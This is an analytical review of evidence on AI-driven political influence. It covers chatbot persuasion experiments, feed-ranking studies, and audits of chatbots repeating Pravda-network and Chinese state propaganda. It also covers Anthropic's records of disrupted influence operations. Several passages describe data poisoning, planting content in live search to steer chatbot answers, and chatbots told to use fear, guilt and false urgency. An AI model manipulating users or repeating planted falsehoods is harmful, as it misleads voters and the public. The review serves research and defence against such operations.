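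Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, found something similar in real elections. Before the 2024 US presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in the Nature commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that support for the candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. They put the effect of ordinary political advertising at less than one percentage point of vote choice. The chatbots persuaded people who opposed the candidate more than existing supporters, and talking about policy worked better than talking about personality.

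Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, where the shift among voters who opposed the candidate was larger, at about 10 points. A chatbot also shifted Massachusetts residents' views on a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs by more than 10 points. The effect in the American presidential race may have been small because most people already had firm views about Trump and Harris. In all three countries the models relied mainly on facts and evidence, and those arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though the researchers had told them to be truthful.

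The main American experiment can't show how much personal data contributes. The researchers told the chatbot to tailor its arguments to each participant's stated political preferences, so the 2-to-3-point effect includes whatever the tailoring added.

A replication with newer models casts doubt on the role of facts in persuasion. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 Americans, using the same fact-heavy instructions as Hackenburg and colleagues. The instructions gave no advantage overall. They helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 a little but cut GPT-5's effect from 20 percentage points to 11. These figures are changes in the share of people who take a side, so they are not comparable with points on a 0–100 scale. When Chen and colleagues had a model rate the conversations, heavy use of sources and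 numbers had no clear relationship with persuasion. Suggesting a concrete action, such as calling a representative, had the strongest relationship. Asking about the user's own situation and responding to what the user had said were also associated with larger shifts. These are only correlations, and a chatbot may suggest action mostly to people who are already changing their minds.

Chen and colleagues also found that the chatbots were more persuasive than real campaign advertising. On immigration, they raised support for the policy by 20 percentage points, against 13.5 for a video advertisement. The comparison isn't quite even, because the video lasted at most a minute, while the typical conversation contained about 600 words from the chatbot. Kalla's own field experiments with Broockman, however, found no average effect from real campaigning in general elections. Messages that do well in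 a survey, as this advertisement did, can therefore do very little in a campaign.

In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on Lin and Hackenburg's findings, Argyle calls AI "effectively—although not extraordinarily—persuasive". That fits the evidence that chatbots can change political opinions in experiments, even when they know little about the person.

### Studies that disagree about tailoring

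In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), which preceded Hackenburg and colleagues' larger study, Argyle, Busby and colleagues had a language model argue against participants' views. Participants either read a generic message, read one customised to their traits and beliefs, or talked with the model. All three approaches shifted opinions, but neither customising nor conversation was much more persuasive than the single generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues also found little benefit from customising, but they found that conversation was more persuasive than a static message. Their samples were far larger, so they could detect differences that a smaller study would miss.

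The best-known result on the other side comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received basic demographic details about the participant. GPT-4 with those details was more persuasive than human debaters in 64% of the pairs where the two differed in persuasiveness. Without the details, its advantage over humans was not statistically reliable.

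The headline comparison is between a model with personal data and a human without it, so it can't separate the value of the data from any advantage the model has anyway. One result being reliable and the other unreliable also doesn't prove that the two differ. Isolating the value of the data requires comparing the same model with and without it, which Hackenburg and colleagues did on a much larger scale.

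In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) compared AI-written messages with and without personalisation and found that personalisation had a clear benefit. They used psychological profiles, such as personality traits, and tested marketing, health and political messages. Part of the disagreement may come from what they measured. According to *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), the study's outcomes included how persuasive people found a message and how much they were willing to pay or donate. People can find a message persuasive without changing their minds. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats the two as separate outcomes for this reason, citing experiments in which a chatbot's emotional style changed how much people trusted it but had no consistent effect on whether they donated.

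| Study | What the AI knew | Compared with | Outcome | Benefit of personal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinions, reasons, demographics | The same kinds of model without the data | Change in political opinion | Small: 0.43 points |
| Argyle, Busby and colleagues | Traits and beliefs | A generic AI message | Change in political opinion | Little or none |
| Salvi and colleagues | Demographics | Human debaters | Agreement after a debate | Large, but mixed with the model's other advantages |
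| Matz and colleagues | Psychological profile | Messages without personalisation | Ratings of the message, willingness to pay | Clear |
| *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* | Details that fitted the reader or did not | A generic appeal | Donations | In one study of two |

The studies therefore contradict each other less than their headlines do. Tailoring looks most effective when the AI is compared with a human persuader or when people rate the message itself, and least effective when a tailored message is compared with a good generic one from the same model and the outcome is a political opinion. The latter comparison matters most to an influence operation, which can produce the generic message for almost nothing and has to decide whether a profile is worth paying for.

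A psychological profile may still be more useful than a list of demographic facts. Matz and colleagues' results don't rule this out, and Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test personality traits.

### Memory and manipulation

AI assistants might learn far more about a person from past conversations than from a survey. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran one of the first controlled multi-day tests of this. They had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, another's received a profile based on a long questionnaire about each person's life and personality, and a third's started afresh each day.

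Participants clearly noticed the personalisation, but it changed little. Over the days, all three groups felt closer to the chatbot and rated it as more competent, at about the same rate. Personalisation did not make people more likely to accept impossible suggestions, and after the first session those with personalised chatbots were less willing to take advice. The researchers suggest that a chatbot that seems to know people too early may feel intrusive. But the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember yet, so its instructions to personalise may have been the cause.

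Two small results point the other way, though both come from exploratory analyses that the researchers did not correct for the number of tests they ran. People whose chatbot had a memory accepted somewhat more of its plausible suggestions. The amount of personal information they shared also grew faster from day to day, although they did not report more intimate conversations. If this faster growth in sharing holds up, it matters less for persuasion than for the exposure of personal data, because an assistant that remembers would gradually collect the kind of record that Brcic worries about.

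These chatbots gave relationship advice and had no political goal, so the trial is only indirect evidence about propaganda. Five days is also short compared with the months or years someone may use an assistant. The researchers say that email archives or browsing histories might produce different effects.

In an earlier Google DeepMind study of harmful manipulation, Akbulut and colleagues did give a chatbot a hidden goal. The 10,101 participants, from Britain, the United States and India, either discussed public policy, investments or health supplements with Gemini 3 Pro or read cards with one-sided arguments. Some versions of the chatbot had instructions to use tactics such as fear, guilt and false urgency. Others had only the goal and an instruction not to deceive.

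In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the chatbots' replies contained a manipulative tactic when the instructions asked for one, compared with 8.8% when they didn't. Both versions changed more opinions than the cards, and neither was clearly more persuasive than the other. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, and attacks on an opposing group with more. The chatbots also made people more willing to sign a petition, but did not reliably make them more willing to give up part of their bonus payment for the cause. This suggests that people who change their opinion often don't act on it when acting requires a sacrifice.

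None of these conversations used a personal profile, and Akbulut and colleagues leave highly personalised manipulation of vulnerable people to future work. But the philosophical argument about personal data is mostly about such manipulation, and a trial in which a chatbot is given someone's age and political party does not come close to testing it.

### From paid volunteers to real targets

The largest gap between these experiments and an influence operation is attention, because researchers paid people to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants could stop after two exchanges without losing their fee, and the average conversation still lasted seven. But they had signed up for a study, which is very different from scrolling past a stranger's post. Hackenburg and colleagues call attention a critical bottleneck, because the long, fact-filled conversations that persuade best may be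 the hardest to get people to have.

Participants in the election experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), whereas an influence operation hides this. Knowing may have put them on their guard, so a hidden persuader could have a larger effect than the experiments measured. But most of these experiments gave people one advocate and no opponent, which may have inflated the measured effect.

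The experiments are also hard to apply to geopolitics because their samples come mostly from online panels in rich democracies. Hackenburg and colleagues reweighted their data to match the British census and got much the same results, so an unrepresentative panel may not matter much within Britain. Differences between countries may matter much more. Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences between India and the two Western countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. None of the experiments covers a country where the state controls most of the news, and there is no good reason to assume that the 0.43-point figure would apply there.

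Few of the researchers checked whether the changes lasted, and those who did waited only a month. By then, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained in Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment, and about a third remained in Lin and colleagues' American experiment. That is fairly durable for one short conversation, but these results are weak evidence about an operation that contacts the same people every week for a year. Personal data might be more useful in such an operation, since the operator would have time to learn what works on each person.

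The newest models Hackenburg and colleagues tested date from spring 2025, and far more capable ones have appeared since. A stronger model might infer more from the same profile. Chen and colleagues tested models from late 2025 but did not vary how much information the models had about each participant.

The main limitation of these experiments is that they measure average changes of opinion across thousands of people. They have little bearing on how well an operator could use personal data to blackmail, recruit or pressure one official, and no ethics committee would let researchers test that experimentally. Evidence on this has to come from other sources, such as leaked profiles of politicians and records of how operators use the profiles they compile.

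## Experiments and audits of feeds and chatbots

Someone who controls a feed or a chatbot can change what people see without writing any messages. In the best field experiment, seven weeks of exposure to X's ranking algorithm made some American users more sympathetic to the Kremlin's side of the war in Ukraine. Outsiders who plant false stories hoping chatbots will repeat them seem to have had less success, although researchers disagree about how much less.

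### Ranking the feed

A feed algorithm selects and orders the posts each user sees. The usual alternative is a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. These users saw quite different political content and spent less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes or polarisation.

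Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suspected that the Meta experiment was incomplete because it only switched the algorithm off, for people who had already used it for years. If an algorithm changes people when they first use it and the change lasts, switching it off later will appear to have no effect.

X let its users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed in 2023, so Gauthier and colleagues could test the effects of switching in either direction without the company's help. They recruited active American users through the survey firm YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, roughly three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed before the experiment and the rest the chronological one.

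| Outcome | Effect of switching the algorithm on (percentage points) | Effect of switching it off (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Does not have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
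| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically reliable, and none of the effects of switching it off were. The group that switched it off was about three times as large, so a lack of participants doesn't explain the difference. On a combined measure of attitudes to the war, switching the algorithm on moved people towards the Kremlin's position by 0.12 standard deviations. It didn't change which party they identified with, or how warmly they felt about their own party compared with the other one.

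Gauthier and colleagues also found that the algorithm showed people 58% fewer posts from news organisations, 27% more from political activists and 20% more conservative posts than the chronological feed did. People who started using the algorithm began to follow conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. Someone who later switches the algorithm off still follows those accounts. This would explain why the Meta experiment found no effect, and it means that offering a chronological feed may not undo the changes an algorithm has already caused.

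Another possible explanation for the asymmetry is that people who had gone out of their way to choose the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways that affect how they respond to new content. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but they couldn't adjust for personality. The effects seem to come mostly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed.

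The experiment is good evidence that whoever sets the ranking has some power over opinion, but it isn't evidence that Elon Musk, who owns X, used that power on purpose. It took place about a year before Musk endorsed Trump, and an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, under different owners. Deliberate changes to ranking can also affect people's attitudes. Another independent team used a browser extension to move hostile and anti-democratic posts up or down in people's X feeds, which changed how they felt about the opposing party.

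Personal data may have contributed too, because X's algorithm chooses posts for each user individually. Gauthier and colleagues compared the whole algorithm with no algorithm, so they can't say how much of the effect would remain if everyone had seen the same conservative posts.

### Slanted assistants

Companies that make chatbots and writing assistants have a similar opportunity. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did their own answers to a survey afterwards. In *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher and colleagues (2025) had Democrats and Republicans talk freely with a liberal, conservative or neutral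 model while they formed opinions and made political decisions. People tended to move towards the model's slant even when it went against their party.

Someone who asks an AI for help with a paragraph has less reason to be on guard than the participants in Lin and colleagues' election experiments, who expected the AI to try to persuade them. The two writing-help experiments are therefore closer to what an owner could do quietly to millions of users. But both measured opinions immediately after a single session, so neither shows whether the shift would last through a week of ordinary news.

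### How planted material reaches an answer

An outsider who can't set a chatbot's instructions has to go through the text it draws on, and there are two routes.

One way to manipulate a chatbot is to plant claims in its training data. AI companies collect enormous amounts of text from the web, filter it and train a model to predict it. A planted claim has to get through the filter and appear often enough to influence what the model learns, and whoever planted it may wait months for the next model. But the effect is then hard to undo, because removing the influence of particular documents tends to damage the rest of the model.

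The other route is live search. Many chatbots answer questions by looking up web pages and adding their text to the model's instructions, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A planted page needs only to rank near the top for one question, which can happen within hours, and the company can undo the damage by dropping the page from its search results.

Rickli and Knappe's *How AI-era disinformation targets both human and machine cognition* mentions a study in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden vulnerability in a model. Any state can write 250 documents, but planting a hidden vulnerability is different from changing what a model tells ordinary users about NATO, a subject covered by a vast number of other documents in its training data.

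### The Pravda network

The dispute about planted material centres on the pro-Kremlin Pravda network. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network started in April 2022 and grew to about 150 sites, which cover 49 countries and take their articles from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned in February 2025 that the network appeared to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers.

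A month later NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published an audit that seemed to confirm this. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false narratives 33% of the time. They counted 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024. They also quoted John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, telling Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

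*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) questions both the number and the explanation. It says that NewsGuard did not publish all its questions or its scoring rules, used obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and counted answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it.

For their own audit, the researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok on one day in April 2025. They asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, for a total of 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported the false claim. The chatbots cited the Pravda sites in 34 answers (8%), almost all of them from Copilot. Four of those answers used the site to support a false claim. Most of the others included a warning or linked the story to a disinformation campaign, but about a third of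 them treated Pravda's version as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives it more credit than it deserves.

Alyukov and colleagues then looked at which questions had produced the citations. If Russia had "groomed" the models by planting its claims in their training data, they expected Pravda links to appear in answers to all kinds of questions. Instead, 14 came from NewsGuard's very specific questions and 20 from questions the researchers had written to match details that appeared only in Pravda stories, such as claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. Three questions about famous, widely debunked claims produced none. They concluded that the chatbots had cited Pravda because of data voids, where there was little else to find.

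This is a good argument against the idea that Russian text has become part of the models' general knowledge, but a weaker one against deliberate seeding through live search. If an operator invents a story about a laboratory in Armenia, no reliable outlet will have covered it, which creates a data void that the operator's sites fill. Successful seeding would therefore produce the same pattern that Alyukov and colleagues found, with links appearing only for narrow questions. They acknowledge that someone can create a data void artificially. Their audit was also small, with 13 questions, all in English.

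Other evidence on data voids is mixed. Riddle, a site that covers Russian affairs, reports that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue also blamed gaps in reliable information in its audit. Questions about NATO and peace talks produced far more links to pro-Kremlin sites than questions about Ukrainian refugees. But NATO is widely covered, so unless the questions concerned obscure details, something other than thin coverage contributed to the difference. In August 2026 the British fact-checkers Full Fact (2026) found that several models gave misinformation about false claims both before and after Full Fact had published corrections, so publishing reliable information evidently doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will use it.

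### Why the audits disagree

The newest and most systematic audit, Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), supports the sceptics' view. It describes an automated system for questioning many models at a scale that human graders can't manage. Leading chatbots repeated and cited Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier work suggested, and less still when the question was about Ukraine in general rather than a story the Kremlin was promoting. More than half of the answers that gave the Kremlin's perspective also cast doubt on it.

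NewsGuard's results have varied. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists and NewsGuard researchers wrote 30 questions based on recent false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots did surprisingly well, although the AI summaries above search results sometimes did worse. But NewsGuard's regular audits, which test chatbots on false claims about the news in general, have found failure rates of about a third.

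| Audit | What the researchers asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | False narratives from the Pravda network, ten chatbots | Repeated 33% of the time |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 questions on Kremlin claims, some narrow and some broad, four chatbots | 5% of answers supported the claim |
| NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) | False claims in the news, ten chatbots | Repeated 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier |
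| NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) | Ten false claims in the news, 11 chatbots | Repeated more than 28% of the time |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | Kremlin narratives and general questions about Ukraine, at large scale | Much lower than earlier audits suggested |

These numbers measure different things. An auditor who picks ten fresh falsehoods and asks leading questions about them is testing how a chatbot performs at its worst. The result helps the company fix the chatbot, but it is weak evidence of how often ordinary users get false answers, which also depends on how many people ask about those falsehoods.

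Suppose a chatbot receives ten questions about an obscure planted story and gets a third of them wrong, misleading about three people. If it also receives 10,000 ordinary questions about the war and gets only 1% wrong, it misleads 100. Nobody outside the companies knows how many questions of each kind people really ask, so Alyukov and colleagues ask the companies to publish aggregated data on how people use their chatbots.

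The evidence so far suggests that the Pravda network has had little effect on the major chatbots' answers about well-covered subjects. Its claims do appear in answers to narrow questions, especially through some products' search features. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reported in July that the problem persisted.

### State media in the training data

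A government that controls its country's press puts far more text on the web than a network of fake news sites does, and it can do so without AI in mind. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces this text from Chinese newsrooms to the answers of commercial chatbots in six linked studies.

Researchers searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an openly available training dataset, for passages that matched text from about 730,000 Chinese news articles that the state had either scripted or selected for an official app. More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, which is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. The share was higher among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, and it reached almost 24% for some keywords. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known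 government or news site, so blocking official sites would miss most of the material.

Companies don't disclose what they train their models on, so Waight and colleagues tested whether commercial models had memorized text from state-coordinated media. They gave each model the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from that media and checked whether it could complete them. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of the Chinese web.

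To find out whether such text changes a model's answers, they trained a small open model, Llama 2, on additional Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 scripted news articles, the model gave a more favourable answer about the Chinese government than the original model almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates had a smaller effect, so the scripted articles added something beyond any general tendency of text written in China to favour China. Asked in Chinese "Is China an autocracy?", the original model answered that it was, while the one trained on scripted news answered that China is a democratic country.

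The remaining studies looked for the same pattern in products that people use. Research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to questions about Chinese politics asked in both Chinese and English, without knowing which language had been used for each. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to the Chinese government 75% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, the split was about even. The result held for questions that real users had asked. Across 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their language, models' answers in the local language were more favourable to the government where the press was less free.

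No one outside the companies can train a large commercial model twice, once with state media and once without, so the effect of state media on these models remains an inference. The cross-country result is a correlation. But any alternative explanation has to account for all six studies, and Waight and colleagues make a good case that state control of the media is the simplest one. The pattern also appears in newer models. Messing, a co-author, reran the main studies on current models and found a correlation of −0.89 between a country's press freedom and how much more favourable a model is to its government in the local language than in English. The newer models also complete state-media phrases at much higher rates than the old ones.

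Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, measured the share of state media in web data across 114 languages. It was around 0.2% of pages in English in 2025, but much higher in some smaller languages, such as Uyghur (17.8%) and Belarusian (7.8%).

They also found that state media available in English increasingly comes from controlled outlets, meaning those whose editors answer to a government. These outlets produced 39% of state-media pages in 2013 and 93% by mid-2025, with independent public broadcasters such as the BBC producing the rest. The most recent jump happened mostly because independent publishers blocked the programs that collect web pages for AI companies, while the controlled outlets did not. The exact figures depend on which outlets count as controlled. The classification moved the American government's broadcasters, including Voice of America,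 into that category in 2025, and under the 2022 labels the share rose from 33% to 82%. Reputable publishers have a good commercial reason to block AI companies, but doing so increases the share of available pages that comes from government-controlled outlets.

Live search can have a similar effect. Li and colleagues asked four models which country owns each of 251 disputed territories, in the languages of the countries that claim them. Giving a model a country's state media to read moved its answers towards that country's claim, and articles written in English for foreigners had the strongest effect. When the models read state media from all the claimants together, their answers became more consistent across languages but agreed less with Wikipedia, which the researchers used as the standard of accuracy. These were older models, and Li and colleagues haven't yet repeated the test on recent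 ones.

*Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), a NewsGuard audit, found that 11 leading chatbots repeated pro-China false claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% of the time in English. The audit tested only ten claims, so the gap between languages is more informative than either rate.

All of this evidence concerns what chatbots write. Nobody has yet measured whether a slightly more favorable answer about the Chinese Communist Party changes what a reader thinks of it. The experiments with slanted assistants make such an effect plausible, but those assistants had a stronger, deliberate slant.

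### The Talarico video

On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared on X in which a man falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of sexual misconduct. The man claimed to be a former student of Talarico's, and the video was probably AI-generated. More than 850,000 people viewed it in a day, after which X suspended the account that posted it. The analysis firm Graphika and other researchers traced the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group that specialises in fake whistleblowers and had made a similar accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president, in 2024.

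The next morning, Google's Gemini, the AI Overview at the top of Google's search results and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated the claim when NewsGuard asked about it. AI Overview cited pages that did not mention the matter. Jessica Brandt, a former US intelligence official, recounts the episode in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* and notes that Google and Microsoft had announced election safeguards a month earlier.

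The case fits the data-void account closely, because for some hours the only material about the accusation was the accusation itself. On October 21, Lead Stories published a correction, *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026), in which the real Zyon Lewis, whose identity the video had used, said that the man in it was someone else. Brandt doubts that Storm-1516 was aiming at chatbots and thinks it may have benefited from them by accident. Lawfare likewise distinguishes this group's stories, which spread so widely that they end up in search results, from deliberate attempts to corrupt AI systems.

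Whether or not the operators intended this, it would help if chatbots told users when a claim is only a few hours old and no reliable outlet has confirmed it.

Brandt also argues that the chatbots made the story seem authoritative by presenting it as an answer, and helped it reach a much broader audience than a social media post could. The first claim is reasonable, but no published figures support the second. X's count shows that the video was widely seen there, but nobody has published how many people asked a chatbot about Talarico that morning, and many of those who did had presumably already seen the video. For them, the chatbot was a chance to check the story, but it gave the wrong answer. That may be worse than reaching a few thousand new people, because someone who looks up a claim and sees it confirmed has little reason to check again.

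The operation didn't depend much on personal data, since the operators needed only one real person's name and a public figure with an election coming up. The case also gives little support to the power view, because Storm-1516 controlled none of the companies whose products carried its story.

### Simulated crowds

Schroeder and colleagues' warning about AI swarms depends on two claims: that agents can coordinate without much human help, and that people will mistake the result for public opinion. Researchers have some evidence on the first. Rickli and Knappe cite a University of Southern California study as proof that the danger is "not hypothetical". In that study, 500 AI agents on a simulated social network coordinated independently to promote a political candidate.

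The simulation suggests that an operator could hand over some of the work of running fake accounts to software. But it provides very little evidence about how people would react, because software played the audience as well as the campaigners. The audience's reactions were a language model's predictions of how people behave on social media. Simulated users don't scroll past a post because they are tired, ask a sister what she thinks or hear the other side on the radio. If they start to favor the candidate, the cause may be that language models are inclined to agree with text in front of them.

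A simulated platform also leaves out the companies that remove accounts, as X did with the one that posted the Talarico video. And real operators have to find an audience before they can show it a false consensus. Testing the second claim requires an experiment in which people see the same message either from one account or from many that appear independent. Running it covertly on a real platform would mean manipulating people without their consent, so the evidence will probably have to come from volunteers in artificial feeds or from swarms that get caught.

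### Owners and outsiders

A chatbot can give the same answer whether its owner slanted it or outsiders contaminated the text it draws on. Auditors can often distinguish the two by changing the language or topic of the question. Contamination varies with both, because it depends on what other text is available. An owner's slant should appear in every language, including those with plenty of reliable sources.

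Chinese chatbots show their owners' slant by this test. Messing compared nine current models and found that V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was the most favourable to China in both English and Chinese. In *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, Lin and Blachez (2026) found that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer. Planted text is unlikely to cause these refusals. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* explains that Chinese regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content.

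The method has limits, because owners also choose what their models learn from. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a model's region of origin affects its training data, the languages it supports and its moderation rules, and that outsiders can't easily separate these factors. The problem extends beyond China. Waight and colleagues mention that Musk's company xAI admitted a change to its software had steered the chatbot Grok towards a particular political topic.

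The X experiment and the Chinese chatbots therefore support the power view, while the Talarico case and the Pravda citations support the information-ecosystem view. State media in the training data supports both. A government's control of its own press produces the text, but the text affects foreign companies' chatbots only because AI companies train on what is free and because some languages have too little other text.

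Which view is right matters because the remedies for contamination all rely on the owner. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how one developer filtered Russian state propaganda out of its training data, partly by topic, on the grounds that Russian law has silenced people who would have written anything else on those subjects. A search company can warn users when sources are thin. Neither step helps if the owner is doing the manipulating, and an owner who filters text by political topic has the tools needed to slant a model. Protection against an owner has to come from people the owner doesn't control, such as outside auditors, or from competing products that users can switch to.

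Filtering also can't make up for missing independent reporting. A developer can remove state media from its Belarusian-language data, but a Belarusian who asks about the president will get a better answer only if independent journalists have published work in Belarusian that AI companies can access.

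## What AI companies' misuse records show

Operators often use commercial AI models to plan and write influence campaigns, so the companies that run those models can see some campaigns while they are being built. The companies' published records suggest that campaigns reach the most people through news outlets that already have an audience, whether the operator owns the outlet or fools its editors. The records are much less informative about personal data, because the operators who relied on it most often targeted only a few people.

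Anthropic's September 2026 report is the most detailed. It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A social media platform usually notices an operation once its posts are circulating, whereas Anthropic may see the plans, target lists and drafts. But Anthropic can't track the content after it leaves Claude, so it then depends on public sources and other investigators. Outsiders also helped Anthropic find some of the operations. A tip from the research group All Eyes on Wagner led it to a Russian operation in the Central African Republic, and a tip from OpenAI led it to a Kenyan operation.

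### Nine influence operations

Anthropic describes nine influence operations and rates eight of them on the Breakout Scale. It didn't sort them by vulnerability, so the third column below is an interpretation of the cases and lists the main weakness first.

| Who ran it | Target | Weakness exploited | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Russian state operation based in Bangui | The public in the Central African Republic | Power structures (a Russian-founded radio station), information ecosystem | Four |
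| LKM Company, a French advertising agency, for unknown clients | Readers on six continents, especially in the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo | Information ecosystem (about 70 fake news sites) | Two |
| A commercial platform linked to a Turkish technology company | Malaysian voters | Personal data (voter records), information ecosystem | Two |
| Staff and contractors of Russian state media | Audiences in Moldova, Latin America and Africa, and RT's viewers worldwide | Power structures (state-owned outlets) | None given |
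| Three Iranian state propaganda bodies | Iranians and foreign audiences | Power structures, information ecosystem | Three |
| One person in Bangladesh, with no known sponsor | Rural supporters of the Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024 | Information ecosystem (an audience with limited literacy) | Three |
| People linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group | Iranians at home and abroad | Personal data, surveillance capacity | Two |
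| One Kenyan marketer, with no known sponsor | Kenyan social media users | Information ecosystem | One |
| An operator linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | UN human rights bodies, European politicians, social media users | Information ecosystem (a copied human rights group), personal data | Three |

Counting rows is a poor way to rank the four candidates. The information ecosystem appears in seven of the nine rows, partly because investigators of influence operations look for fake accounts and fake news sites. Surveillance appears only once because Anthropic put most of its surveillance cases in a separate part of its report.

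Comparing individual cases is more useful. LKM's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. It had Claude rewrite the same news story with opposite political slants for different audiences, published the results under the names of invented journalists, and promoted them through more than 250 fake commenting accounts. Anthropic found little sign that real people engaged with most of this content.

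In the Central African Republic, a single Russian-speaking operator used Claude to turn talking points into scripts and posts for Radio Lengo Songo, a station founded in 2017 by the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. The operation also got material onto the national broadcaster by offering places on a Russian training programme for foreign journalists in exchange for airtime. Listeners heard Russian state material as ordinary local programming. Most of the output favoured the country's government and Wagner and attacked France and the domestic opposition, so the same propaganda benefited both a foreign power and a sitting government.

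These two cases match the pattern in Anthropic's records, in which operators reached their largest real audiences through state media. The four Russian state-media accounts show how AI is used within an established outlet. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to turn local news, polls and opposition posts into Russian-language articles. Several outlets then repeated the same story, which made it look independently confirmed. Another user, an employee of a state-owned outlet, wrote captions and voiceover scripts for live television, at least one of which aired.

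Even for these cases, few figures are available. Anthropic matched one of the Moldovan texts to a Telegram post with about 2,000 views, but it can't tell how much of the outlets' output came from Claude. It published no audience figures for the radio station.

### Whether this ranks power above data

The two operations that relied most on profiles of their targets both got a Two, and the radio operation got a Four. These ratings are weak evidence that owning a channel matters more than having data, though that may be true.

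Only one operation that worked mainly through a state-backed broadcaster has a rating. The MEK's political front also had a television channel, satellite and shortwave radio, but Anthropic still rated that operation a Two because the material spread only through the group's own media and its amplifier accounts. In the Central African Republic, other local news outlets carried the material. Owning a station evidently isn't enough for a higher rating unless people outside the owner's circle spread what it broadcasts.

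The Malaysian platform's builders used census data and millions of voter records to target disputes over race, religion and royalty in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. The platform had little time to show results, because its builders registered the domain of their fake news site only in May 2026 and Anthropic's report covers nothing later than August. The platform's dashboards recorded millions of views for one politician's account, but that figure can't be used to measure persuasion, since the software was designed to manufacture views and its operators reported the numbers themselves. The case shows that a company expected clients to pay for targeting based on voter data, but not that the targeting persuaded anyone. The small gain from personalisation that Hackenburg and colleagues measured gives some reason to doubt that it would have persuaded many people.

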